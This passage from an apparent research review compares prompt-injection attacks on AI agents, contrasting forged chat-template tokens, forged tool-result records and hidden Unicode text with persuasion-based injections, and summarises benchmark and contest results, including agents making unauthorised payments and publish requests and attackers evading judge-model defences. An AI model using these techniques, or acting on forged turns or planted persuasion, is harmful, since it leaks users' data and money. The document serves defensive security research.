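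Keeping a template secret may not protect a model if its developer has released an open-weight relative. OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's template, but the template of its open-weight GPT-oss raised attack success on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%. Grok-2's template raised attack success on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. The template of Google's open-weight Gemma-3 had a much smaller effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising attack success from 8.2% to 10.3%. Mixing several templates in one injection also succeeded more often than the plain command on all three models tested, so an attacker may not need to know which model an agent uses. Automated attacks such as Phantom also reduce the manual work of finding a forged template that succeeds.

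The exact template matters partly because of the reserved tokens that mark turns. To find out why these tokens influence models, Zhan and colleagues compared three pairs of models, each with a base model and a version trained to follow instructions in a chat format. In every pair, the trained version favoured the attacker's tool more strongly when the forged marker was a reserved token. Chat training thus also seems to make forged turns more effective.

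Their experiments included a version of the attack with role labels in plain words, such as "System", much like the labels in the persuasive transcripts. On InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, forged markers that reached the model as reserved tokens succeeded 47 to 72 percentage points more often than these plain labels across four model families. On GLM-4.5, the forged markers succeeded 71.5% of the time, while the plain labels never succeeded.

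The advantage of reserved tokens carries over to longer tasks. On AgentDojo, forged markers succeeded more often as reserved tokens than as ordinary text, by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B. Compared with InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, the gap was slightly larger on Qwen3-8B (up from 8.1 points) but smaller on Qwen3-32B (down from 18.0).

### Do forged formats still work on 2026 models?

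The models in the four-way comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injections. Edelman and colleagues came closest to repeating the comparison on current models, with their role-spoofing attack. Their main AgentDojo test favoured the attacker, so they also tested the attack under stricter conditions.

AgentDojo converts tool results to the YAML data format by default, which changes some of the characters an attacker might use. In this format, GPT-5.4 carried out the malicious request 49.6% of the time when it was injected and 57.3% when the real user made it, while the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. When the researchers switched the tool results to JSON, a more common format, and escaped the quotation marks and line breaks in the attack, Opus 5 followed the injection 27.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the user's request. The benchmark's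 default format had apparently protected Opus 5 more than the model's ability to recognise a forged turn.

These results also suggest that forged tags have a limit. They give the injection roughly the user's authority, so a model that would refuse the user will probably refuse the attacker too. To measure whether models fall for the forged tags, apart from whether they would refuse the request anyway, Edelman and colleagues built a second test in which the attacker asks for ordinary things that a user might well want, such as forwarding an email. In that test, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. Forged format is therefore most dangerous when the harmful action looks routine, as forwarding an email or approving a payment usually does.

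The study doesn't include a plain command for comparison, so it can't show how much of the success came from format. Fisher's small test, posted on LessWrong, did include one, and it suggests that a gap between plain and forged commands remains on Claude Opus 5.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, isolated format more strictly, although they tested models on text processing rather than as agents. They gave five open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a passage, and placed an unrelated instruction in the passage. They kept the instruction the same and varied only the marker in front of it.

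| Marker in front of the instruction | Success, averaged over models |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Altered imitation of a turn marker | 93.0% |
| Exact forged user turn | 99.9% |
| Exact forged system turn | 46.9% |

The imitation did almost as well as the real marker, which seems to conflict with the evidence that reserved tokens matter. But these models already obeyed the unmarked instruction most of the time. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to treat the user's message as data, the unmarked instruction succeeded only 4.1% and 0.0% of the time on two of the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The exact forged turn still succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. When the same marker arrived as ordinary text, success fell to 50.0% and 23.3%.

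A forged marker can help an attack more when the model has been told to ignore embedded commands. On an undefended model, a forged turn adds only about 37 points because the plain command already works well. It adds 94 and 99 points on these two models because almost nothing else gets through. This pattern isn't general, since the same instruction stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B and had no effect on gpt-oss-20b.

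Forging a system turn worked less well than using no marker at all, so imitating a higher-ranked role does not always help an attack. Copying a trusted format helps only if the model responds to that format, in that position, by carrying out the instruction.

### Forged data fields in tool results

An attacker can forge parts of a tool result without giving the agent an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. Suppose an agent's email tool returns an email as a record with a sender, a subject and a body. The email service fills in the sender, so the agent has good reason to trust it. The attacker controls the body and writes text there that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, apparently from the user's colleague Alice. The agent then reads the record as two emails,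 one of them from Alice.

This differs from the forged role tags above in what the model mistakes the text for. The researchers write the agent's input as instructions *I*, trusted data *D*ₜ (such as the sender field) and untrusted data *D*ᵤ (such as the body). The attacker adds text *A* to the untrusted data. If the attack is an ordinary injected instruction, the model responds roughly as though *A* were part of the instructions:

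LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ)

In agent data injection, it responds as though *A* were part of the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ + *A*, *D*ᵤ)

In the second case, the agent continues with the user's task but relies on false facts. If a programmer asks a coding agent to apply the fix recommended by a project's maintainer, a stranger can get the agent to run a command of their choice by forging a comment from the maintainer. The agent is following the user's instructions, so training it to ignore instructions in tool results doesn't address the problem.

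Choi and colleagues compared data injections with instruction injections on AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. They wrote 108 data injections and ran 935 of the benchmark's existing instruction injections. The data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time and the instruction injections 0.2%.

This large difference overstates the advantage of forged data. The instruction injections were public attacks that developers have been able to train against since 2024, while the data injections were new and written for the study. CAISI's comparison of old and new attacks showed that an attack's novelty can matter a lot. The attackers' goals also differed, because a data injection can succeed by corrupting the answer to the user's question, such as the total of a list of payments, without making the agent do anything new. A fair test would use equally new attacks of both kinds to pursue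 the same goal. The 49.1% is also a benchmark result, not a failure rate for the commercial browser and coding agents on which the researchers demonstrated the attack.

A second experiment tested how easily models misread forged records. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. With JSON records, the forgery fooled them 31–43% of the time. With simplified descriptions of web pages, where the forged item was a button, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

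When the researchers replaced JSON's quotation marks and brackets with other characters, including some that no JSON parser would accept, the forgery still succeeded against GPT-5.2 36–43% of the time. Completeness mattered more than correct punctuation, as a complete fake record succeeded against the six models 31–43% of the time, compared with 12–20% for fake fields that didn't form a valid record. Ordinary punctuation has no reserved tokens to distinguish real boundaries from imitations, and the models seem to rely on the record's overall shape.

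Knowing the right labels can still be essential, as with chat templates. Browser agents refer to buttons by short identifiers, and the forged button has to reuse a real button's identifier. When the researchers randomized the identifiers and the attacker didn't know them, success on web pages fell to zero for all six models, but it returned to 60–100% when the attacker had the correct identifier.

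Agent data injection is a format-level attack because it depends on making the attacker's text look like tool output. But it often forges a reason to comply, such as a trusted sender or an official role. A stranger who claims in a comment to be the maintainer is using persuasion, and an agent can check that claim against the author field, but the check fails if the attacker has forged that field.

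### Encoded and invisible text

Encoding also changes an injection's format, but it hides the instruction from people and filters rather than giving it extra authority, as a forged tag is meant to. The attack can also fail if the model doesn't decode the instruction correctly.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) used Unicode characters that don't appear on screen to hide an instruction in each trivia question to give a particular wrong answer. Graves tested two encodings on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, and collected 8,308 responses. Some versions of the system prompt explained how to decode the hidden text, and some models could run Python code.

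Averaged over all encoded questions, no model without the code tool followed the hidden instruction more than 16.9% of the time. With the tool, the rate ranged from 1.6% on GPT-4o-mini to 71.2% on Claude Sonnet 4. The models that complied usually wrote a short program to decode the characters. Running code makes agents more useful, but it also lets them read instructions that a chatbot would probably miss.

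These averages overstate the danger from a web page because they include tests where the system prompt, which an outside attacker can't edit, told the model how to decode the text. When given no hints, models complied at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and 0–11% with it. The near-perfect rates that Graves reports, up to 100% for some models, occurred only when models had both the tool and a hint. Those rates measure whether a model can decode the text when told how, not whether it will do so unprompted.

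The most effective encoding also differed between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so an attacker has to know something about the target, as with chat templates. The wording of the hidden instruction had no consistent effect. Telling the model to ignore earlier instructions lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% on Claude Opus 4 but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.

Graves didn't test the same instructions in visible text, so the experiment can't show how much encoding them lowers an attacker's success rate. The hidden instructions were also to give a wrong answer to a trivia question, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request to send someone's files to a stranger. The results are therefore better evidence of whether models can read hidden text than of how often agents would act on it.

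An attacker who only needs to hide text from people can often leave its characters unchanged, so the model has nothing to decode. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that was invisible on the page but present in the PDF's text. When asked for complete worked answers, Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. The test was small and informal, and an extra algebra problem is harmless and close to what the user wanted.

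## Experiments that change an injection's argument

Changing only an injection's argument is harder than changing only its format. An experimenter can add a forged tag without changing the injection's wording, but a new reason needs new words, which often make the text longer or change its tone. ChatInject's persuasive dialogue, for example, also looked like a transcript. A few studies avoid this problem by using pairs of prompts that differ in a single cue, but the largest of them tested chat requests, not agents. Most studies on agents change the injection's layout or placement along with its argument.

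### Cialdini's principles in chat requests

Researchers usually take their arguments from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* describes seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request. He also co-wrote *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the principles work on language models.

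Researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. For each persuasion principle, they wrote two prompts of similar length, tone and context, only one of which used the principle. In the authority pair, for example, the question comes either from a famous scientist or from a stranger. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

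| Principle | What people respond to | Compliance, control | Compliance, with principle | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | What they have already said or done | 47% | 83% | +36 |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% | +22 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | +19 |
| Authority | Experts and officials | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Scarcity | Limited supply or time | 54% | 63% | +9 |
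| Liking | Praise and similarity | 19% | 26% | +7 |
| Reciprocity | Favours they have received | 24% | 31% | +7 |
| **All seven** | | 35.3% | 51.3% | +16 |

Every principle raised compliance on all three models, and 19 of the 21 differences were statistically significant. The persuasive cue therefore made a difference in this study, where the text always came from the user. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, absurd justifications worked as well as plausible ones, but they imitated the model's own reasoning.

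The control rates are more surprising, ranging from 19% to 57% even though the controls asked the same models about the same substances and left out the principle. The scene around the question therefore changed compliance by up to 38 percentage points, more than twice the average effect of a principle. The commitment control was just the bare question, and the models complied with it 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. An attacker using any of those four would have done better simply to ask. The experiment shows that a persuasive cue helps within a given scene, but not that persuasion beats a plain request.

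Commitment had the largest effect, but its two prompts also differ in structure, because the model answers an easier question before the real one in the persuasive version and has no earlier exchange in the control. The other six principles had an average effect of about 12 points. An attacker who plants text on a web page can't easily get the agent to agree to something first. He would have to claim that it had already agreed or forge a turn in which it did, and forging a turn would make the attack format-level.

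Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the 16 points may not apply to requests that models refuse almost every time. The researchers warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on each prompt's wording.

Another chat study suggests that any such ranking would differ between models. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 520 harmful requests using each principle, then tested the rewritten requests on six older open-weight models. Authority was the most effective principle on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 and the least effective on Llama 3.

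The same study reports large overall gains, such as a rise from 20.0% to 45.8% on Llama 3, but the original request got one attempt, while the persuasive version counted as a success if any of its seven rewrites worked. Seven independent attempts that each succeeded 8.4% of the time would produce the 45.8%. The rewrites aren't really independent, so the true rate per attempt is probably higher, but the result doesn't show that a persuasive rewrite works better than the original.

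Both studies tested models in chat, not as agents. The user made the request, and the model only had to decide whether the content was acceptable. An agent that reads the same words on a web page also has reason to refuse because a stranger wrote them. Chat tests don't measure whether persuasion can overcome that additional reason, so the 16 points can't be compared with the 23 points that forged tags added on AgentDojo.

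### Persuasive text on web pages

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests persuasion on agents that browse copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The agent does an ordinary task, such as looking up a calendar event, and comes across text that urges it to click on something. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks, which takes it to a site the attacker controls.

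TRAP builds each injection from separate parts, including a Cialdini principle and a manipulation method borrowed from jailbreaks, such as role-play or an order to ignore earlier instructions. The researchers also varied whether the agent had to click a button or a link, where the text appeared on the page, and whether its wording fitted the user's task. The main test combined seven principles, five methods and 18 user tasks, for 630 attempts per model.

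| Model | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |

The average was 25%. Llama 4 Maverick's low rate may reflect poor skill with a browser more than caution, since it completed only about a fifth of the ordinary tasks. All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

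The benchmark is more useful for comparing the parts of an injection. Each principle appeared in 540 attempts and each method in 756, so dividing the published counts by these totals gives success rates. Smaller tests covered the other three factors.

| What changed | Least effective | Most effective | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion principle | Unity, 18% | Social proof, 32% | 14 |
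| Manipulation method | Order to ignore instructions, 15% | Fixed suffix, 31% | 16 |
| Fit to the user's task (calendar) | Generic wording, 3% | Tailored wording, 19% | 15 |
| Button or link (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Link, 6% | Button, 46% | 40 |
| Place on a profile site | Random post, 4% | "About" section, 52% | 48 |

Placement and the choice of button or link affected the success rate far more than the persuasion principle did. Placement mattered because the user had asked whether a job candidate could work in the EU, so the agent had good reason to read the candidate's profile closely and little reason to read a random post. The button and link versions used the same 35 texts and the same email task, and their success rates differed by at least 40 points on all three models tested. Neither factor is part of the argument, and an attacker could also put a forged tag in the same section or next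 to the same button, so these gaps don't show that either kind of injection is more dangerous.

Tailoring is closer to persuasion because it makes the reason for clicking fit what the user wants. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the words, for instance by offering access to the event's details instead of to "the content". The attack's success rate rose from 3% to 19% on the calendar task and from 7% to 17% on a food delivery task. They tested only these two tasks, and tailoring slightly lowered the attack's success rate against DeepSeek-R1 on one of them.

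Every injection in TRAP uses one of the seven principles, so the benchmark can show that social proof worked better than unity, but not how much either adds to a plain command. The manipulation methods are also hard to sort into format and persuasion. Repeated examples of the desired behaviour, which are closer to format, succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 20% for role-play. This suggests that format may be more effective, but the texts differ in too many other ways to be sure.

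Persuasive text seems to carry over between models better than forged tags do. Of the injections that worked on GPT-5, 74–90% also worked on each of the other five models, whereas a forged chat template usually lost most of its effect on a model with a different template. An attacker could develop persuasive text on the most resistant model and expect much of it to work on other models. The wording may explain only part of this carryover, because 96% of the successful attacks on GPT-5 used buttons, which worked better on every model.

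### False documents in a believable workplace

An attacker can also plant a document that makes a harmful step look like part of the agent's job. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, studied this in simulated workplaces covering 14 fields, with working imitations of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. For the legal tasks, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the attacks and had up to five rounds to revise each one against an agent running GPT-5.1.

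When this attacker could change only the material in the victim's working environment, it succeeded in 64% of legal tasks and 18% of finance tasks. The legal attacks relied mostly on invented confidential memos in the firm's document store and false instructions from a partner in case notes.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to which sources agents have learned to trust. An agent working as a junior lawyer is supposed to follow the partner's notes, and the false note appears where a real one would. In finance, the attacker had to plant text on web pages, and agents are less likely to treat those as authoritative.

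This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the two fields differ in their tasks and the attacker's goals as well as in where the text appears. A cleaner test would put the partner's instruction on a web page, or an unexplained order in the case notes. Placement clearly matters in the same data, since the attacker's success rate in the legal tasks rose to 91% when it could instead alter the descriptions of the agent's tools.

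The 64% figure is also for an attacker who could edit a firm's case notes. That takes an insider or a compromised system, while anyone can send an email. The attacker also kept revising its text against GPT-5.1, so the figure measures how often it eventually found text that worked on that model.

Chen and colleagues then ran a fixed set of the attacks, including those in tool descriptions, on other agents. Legal attacks succeeded more often than finance attacks on six of the eight agents in their main comparison. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 58.1% of the time in legal tasks and 35.9% in finance. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly more vulnerable in finance (60.0% against 56.3%). In a separate set of legal results, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the injection only 9.5% of the time and usually ignored it and finished the user's task. But it was much less resistant when the harmful step looked routine, such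 as copying one more person on a draft.

A second legal experiment gives a better idea of what a believable setting adds, because it kept the attacker's goals the same. The attacker was the user, who wanted things like fabricated evidence or a forged court order. When the user asked for these outright, nine combinations of model and agent software complied 1.5–24% of the time. When the user presented the same goals as routine legal assignments, and could also plant documents and alter tool descriptions, the success rate rose to 20–64%. On GPT-5.4, it rose from 3.5% to 54.0%.

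A believable setting changes what the request appears to be, so an agent may do something it would refuse if asked openly. Forged role tags probably can't do this, since they give an injection only the user's authority. If a believable setting has the same effect in text planted by third parties, persuasion could do more damage per success than forged tags, even if it succeeds less often. The experiment is only suggestive because it changed the wording, the documents and the tool descriptions at the same time.

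### Agents that persuade other agents

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) reports the cleanest test of how argument affects an agent, and one of the smallest. The experiment changed a single clause of a message and kept the request, the evidence and the user's permissions the same. Every agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a home computer.

In the test, an agent prepares a factual briefing with help from other agents. It has agreed to draft the briefing and have it reviewed, but the user hasn't given permission to publish. Another agent then proposes publishing it. One version of the proposal ends by asking the recipient to consider it on its merits, and the other cites the earlier agreement as a reason to publish. Citing the agreement raised the number of unauthorised requests to publish from 26 to 58 out of 60. None of the 60 pairs changed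 in the other direction. A separate program that checks permissions blocked all of these requests.

This is strong evidence that one clause of argument can change what an agent tries to do. The speaker wasn't forged, since the software correctly identified the other agent throughout. But in a control condition with no earlier agreement, the agent made an unauthorised request in all 60 cases. The agreement contained rules about careful checking, so it may have made the agent more cautious. The appeal may then have undone that caution without making the agent more likely to make unauthorised requests than it would have been without the agreement.

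Boots found no effect of authority, but its test left almost no room for one. The recipient never complied when another agent asked it to mark an unsupported fact as verified, and always complied when asked for an action the user hadn't approved, whether or not the other agent claimed an official role. Compliance rates of 0% and 100% can't show whether authority would matter for a model that sometimes refuses.

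A follow-up the next month, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), had similar trouble with social proof. The recipient marked an unsupported claim as verified in 47 of 60 cases when several publishers repeated it and in 45 of 60 when all the reports came from a single publisher, a difference that was not statistically significant. On one of the two tasks, the recipient accepted the claim every time in both versions. An attacker facing this model has little need to fake a consensus, because a single publisher is usually enough.

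The follow-up also tested whether letting agents publish reports would spread the damage through a network of 12 agents. Errors and unauthorised requests reached 40.0% of the downstream agents whether or not agents could publish. In both cases, agents could pass material to each other privately, so the misleading claims could spread without being published.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on much stronger models and over whole conversations. An attacker, played by GPT-5.4, sends messages to an agent that manages someone's payments, shopping and other accounts. The attacker might pose as a relative, ask for a small sum and work up to a large one, switching from urgency to emotional pressure if the agent refuses. It can't change the system prompt or plant instructions in tool results. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or leaks sensitive information.

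On the Chinese-language tasks, success ranged from 16.9% on GPT-6 to 84.3% on Qwen3-8B. Agents could often check the attacker's story, for example by calling the relative, but none checked more than 32% of the claims it should have. SEA has no version in which the attacker simply asks for the money, so it can't separate the effect of persuasion from the agents' general willingness to pay. It does show that an attacker can defeat current agents through ordinary messages, without forging any format.

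He and colleagues also ran each task with blunt orders added to the attacker's messages, such as orders to ignore the agent's safety rules. They call this prompt injection, but in this report's terms it adds a plain command to persuasion.

| Model (Chinese tasks) | Success, persuasion only | Success, with commands | Average loss, persuasion only | Average loss, with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
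| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | ¥67 | ¥437 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | ¥53 | ¥496 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | ¥142 | ¥46 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | ¥1,207 | ¥506 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | ¥1,737 | ¥1,170 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | ¥3,536 | ¥891 |
| **Average of all 11 models** | 53.9% | 63.6% | ¥1,526 | ¥634 |

Adding the commands to persuasion more than tripled the success rate on GPT-5.4 but more than halved it on Claude Opus 4.6. A model's resistance to persuasion alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond when an attacker combines persuasion with something else. A safety instruction in GPT-5.4's system prompt cut the success rate of persuasion alone to 0.6%, but attacks that added commands still succeeded 45.0% of the time.

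On average, the commands made attacks succeed more often but cut the money lost per task by more than half. The extra successes may have been small payments or leaks of information, which also count as successes. On nine of the 11 models, attacks took more money when they left the commands out and relied on the conversation.

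## What human attackers use and what works: contests and labelled collections

In most of the experiments so far, researchers or their software wrote the injections. In contests, hundreds of people write them to compete for prize money, so the results show which attacks people choose and how often each one works. Two contests have published enough detail to compare format with persuasion. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena tested models without outside filters, while LLMail-Inject put several known defences around an email assistant.

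### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the Arena for three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 distinct attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

Each of the 41 scenarios begins partway through a conversation, after a user has given the agent an ordinary task. The participant writes text for one fixed place in the material the agent reads next, such as an email, a comment in a code repository or an advert on a web page. In 18 scenarios the agent uses tools in areas such as shopping, healthcare and home automation; in 15 it works on code; and in eight it operates a computer through its screen. The participant can read the conversation so far and knows exactly which action the agent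 has to take. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message.

In most scenarios, the attack also has to stay hidden from the user. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judges whether the agent's reply reveals the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attacks also stayed hidden. For Claude Opus 4.5, about a quarter of the attacks that produced the harmful action stayed hidden. The published success rates therefore understate how often agents took the harmful action.

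The contest's method of counting attempts also lowers the success rates. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts. Unsubmitted attempts count as failures, so the overall success rate is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submitted ones. This partly explains why even the best strategies in the Arena have single-digit success rates, while forged reasoning succeeded 56–70% of the time in Ye and colleagues' agent test.

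The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37, not counting four pilot scenarios. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ones that worked. The developer mattered more than the model's general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

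Developers have since replaced most of these models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds of the Arena up to August 2026 and a larger public challenge that targets agents in their production software. Dziemian and colleagues' strategy ranking covers only the first round.

### Which strategies succeeded most often

Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies by having language models tag the attacks and group similar tags, then checking the groups by hand. They then labelled each attempt with the strategies it used, about four on average. The table sorts the 27 strategies by PIAtlas's rules. Each strategy's rate is the share of attempts using it that succeeded, and the averages give more weight to strategies that participants used more.

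| Kind | Strategies and their success rates | Total uses | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Forged reasoning 4.3%; fake delimiters 4.0%; tool calls written into the text 3.8%; fake user and assistant messages 3.7%; forged tool results 3.7%; fake errors 3.7%; fake system prompt 3.6%; encoding 3.4%; other languages 1.9% | 310,739 | 3.7% |
| Persuasion | Reward and punishment 4.0%; simulation, game or fiction 3.7%; justification 3.5%; social proof 3.5%; authority 3.4%; new persona 3.3%; urgency 3.3%; claim that the action is needed for the user's goal 3.1%; redefined words 1.9%; emotional appeals 1.6% | 435,624 | 3.3% |
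| Neither | Ban on critical thinking 4.1%; scripted reply 3.9%; harmful command chained to harmless ones 3.7%; repetition 3.5%; orders to override rules 3.4%; embedding in legitimate content 3.4%; conditional triggers 3.2%; orders to act silently 3.0% | 339,625 | 3.3% |

Some of these placements are debatable. A fake error, for example, is a forged tool result but also gives the agent a pretext for doing something unusual. Redefining words counts as persuasion here because it relies on a false premise, and leaving it out would raise the persuasion average to 3.4%.

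Format-level attacks succeeded more often than persuasion, but only by about 0.4 percentage points. Promising rewards or threatening punishment worked as often as fake delimiters, and describing the situation as a simulation worked as often as fake messages. But participants used persuasion more often. About half of all attempts included a justification and 41% claimed authority, while 30% contained a fake system prompt and 21% contained fake delimiters.

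The published totals also make it possible to calculate how often attempts without a given strategy succeeded.

| Strategy | Kind | Share of attempts using it | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning | Format | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Fake delimiters | Format | 21% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Fake system prompt | Format | 30% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Encoding | Format | 9% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
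| Reward and punishment | Persuasion | 2% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Justification | Persuasion | 51% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Authority | Persuasion | 41% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Social proof | Persuasion | 6% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Attempts with a justification did about 0.6 points better than attempts without one, and the gap was the same for fake system prompts. The largest gaps were for forged reasoning (1.2 points) and fake delimiters (1.0 points).

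These gaps don't measure the effect of each strategy, because participants chose what to combine it with and where to try it. An attempt with fake delimiters usually used about three other strategies, perhaps including a justification, and any of them could have affected whether it succeeded. Successful attempts used slightly more strategies than average (about 4.3 against 4.0), so the gaps may come partly from participants putting more effort into those attempts.

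The choice of model could also produce differences this small. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Claude Opus 4.5. If participants moved 5% of their attempts with one strategy from Opus to Gemini, that strategy's overall success rate would rise by 0.4 percentage points, about the same as the gap between format and persuasion.

Skill is another possible explanation. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so if a few good attackers preferred forged delimiters, the delimiters would look more effective than they are. Participants could also reuse one strategy many times, and Dziemian and colleagues didn't correct for this.

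Comparing strategies within one developer's models removes some of these problems. Forged reasoning was among the most successful strategies on OpenAI's models, Claude models and open-weight models, and fake delimiters were also near the top for OpenAI and Claude. This is better evidence for format-level attacks than the overall ranking, because OpenAI's models and Claude were among the hardest to attack. The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of each strategy from the effect of whatever participants combined it with.

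Most models also ran with reasoning switched off, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and one version of Kimi K2. This matters most for forged reasoning, because Dziemian and colleagues say it is unclear whether the strategy would work as well on models that reason. Ye and colleagues found that it worked on several reasoning models, but the Arena results can't show whether it would still outperform other strategies on such models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off, so reasoning may make models slightly more resistant to injections in general.

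### Attacks that work on many models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to see which attacks carry over between models. The three strategies that transferred best were all format-level: tool calls written into the text, fake delimiters, and fake user and assistant messages. Each succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with 27% for forged reasoning.

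This seems to conflict with ChatInject and TRAP, where persuasive text transferred between models better than forged templates. But ChatInject copied one model's exact markers, whereas the Arena's categories include any fake delimiter or invented conversation, and many of these don't depend on a particular template. A loose imitation that partly matches several models' formats could transfer better than an exact copy of one. The attacks in the rerun had also already worked at least once, and most used other strategies that could have helped them transfer.

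The 30% figure mostly describes attacks on weaker models, because most of the successes were against those models. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks that succeeded against Opus worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of those that succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A strategy could therefore have a high average transfer rate and still rarely work against the most resistant models.

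The researchers also searched for templates that worked in many scenarios with only small changes. In the most successful one, the attacker told the agent it was inside a simulated world and gave it a fake control panel for the simulation. The template's 63 near-identical versions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The next best, a formal document written as a replacement for the agent's usual guidelines, worked in eight scenarios and on five models.

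The simulation template combines persuasion (the invented world) with format (the fake control panel), as the most successful version of ChatInject did. But one participant wrote all 63 versions of the template, so its reach depends partly on how persistently that person reused it. A search for near-identical text would have missed an equally good idea if its author had reworded it each time.

### LLMail-Inject: attackers facing live defences

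The Arena's organisers asked developers to switch off any filters around their models. In LLMail-Inject, by contrast, participants had to get past defences as well as fool the model. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), 621 people in 224 teams made 370,724 submissions between December 2024 and February 2025.

Participants sent emails to a simulated user whose assistant could read the inbox and send messages. To beat a level, the email had to reach the assistant, avoid the defence and make the assistant take an action the user hadn't requested. The levels combined various inbox set-ups with one of two small models, Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, and one of five defences:

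- a classifier that reads the text
- a classifier that reads the model's hidden states and looks for signs that it has drifted from its task
- a second language model acting as judge
- Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart
- all of these together

Participants knew which defence they faced and could adapt to it, but they couldn't read the assistant's replies. The two best teams still beat 36 levels each.

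One prizewinner's account shows how a defence can lead an attacker to switch formats rather than abandon format-level attacks. Tsun-Han Chiang relied mainly on chat-template tokens because he found that they raised his success rate. The judge model could detect them, so he tried less suspicious-looking markup, other languages and random changes to the characters.

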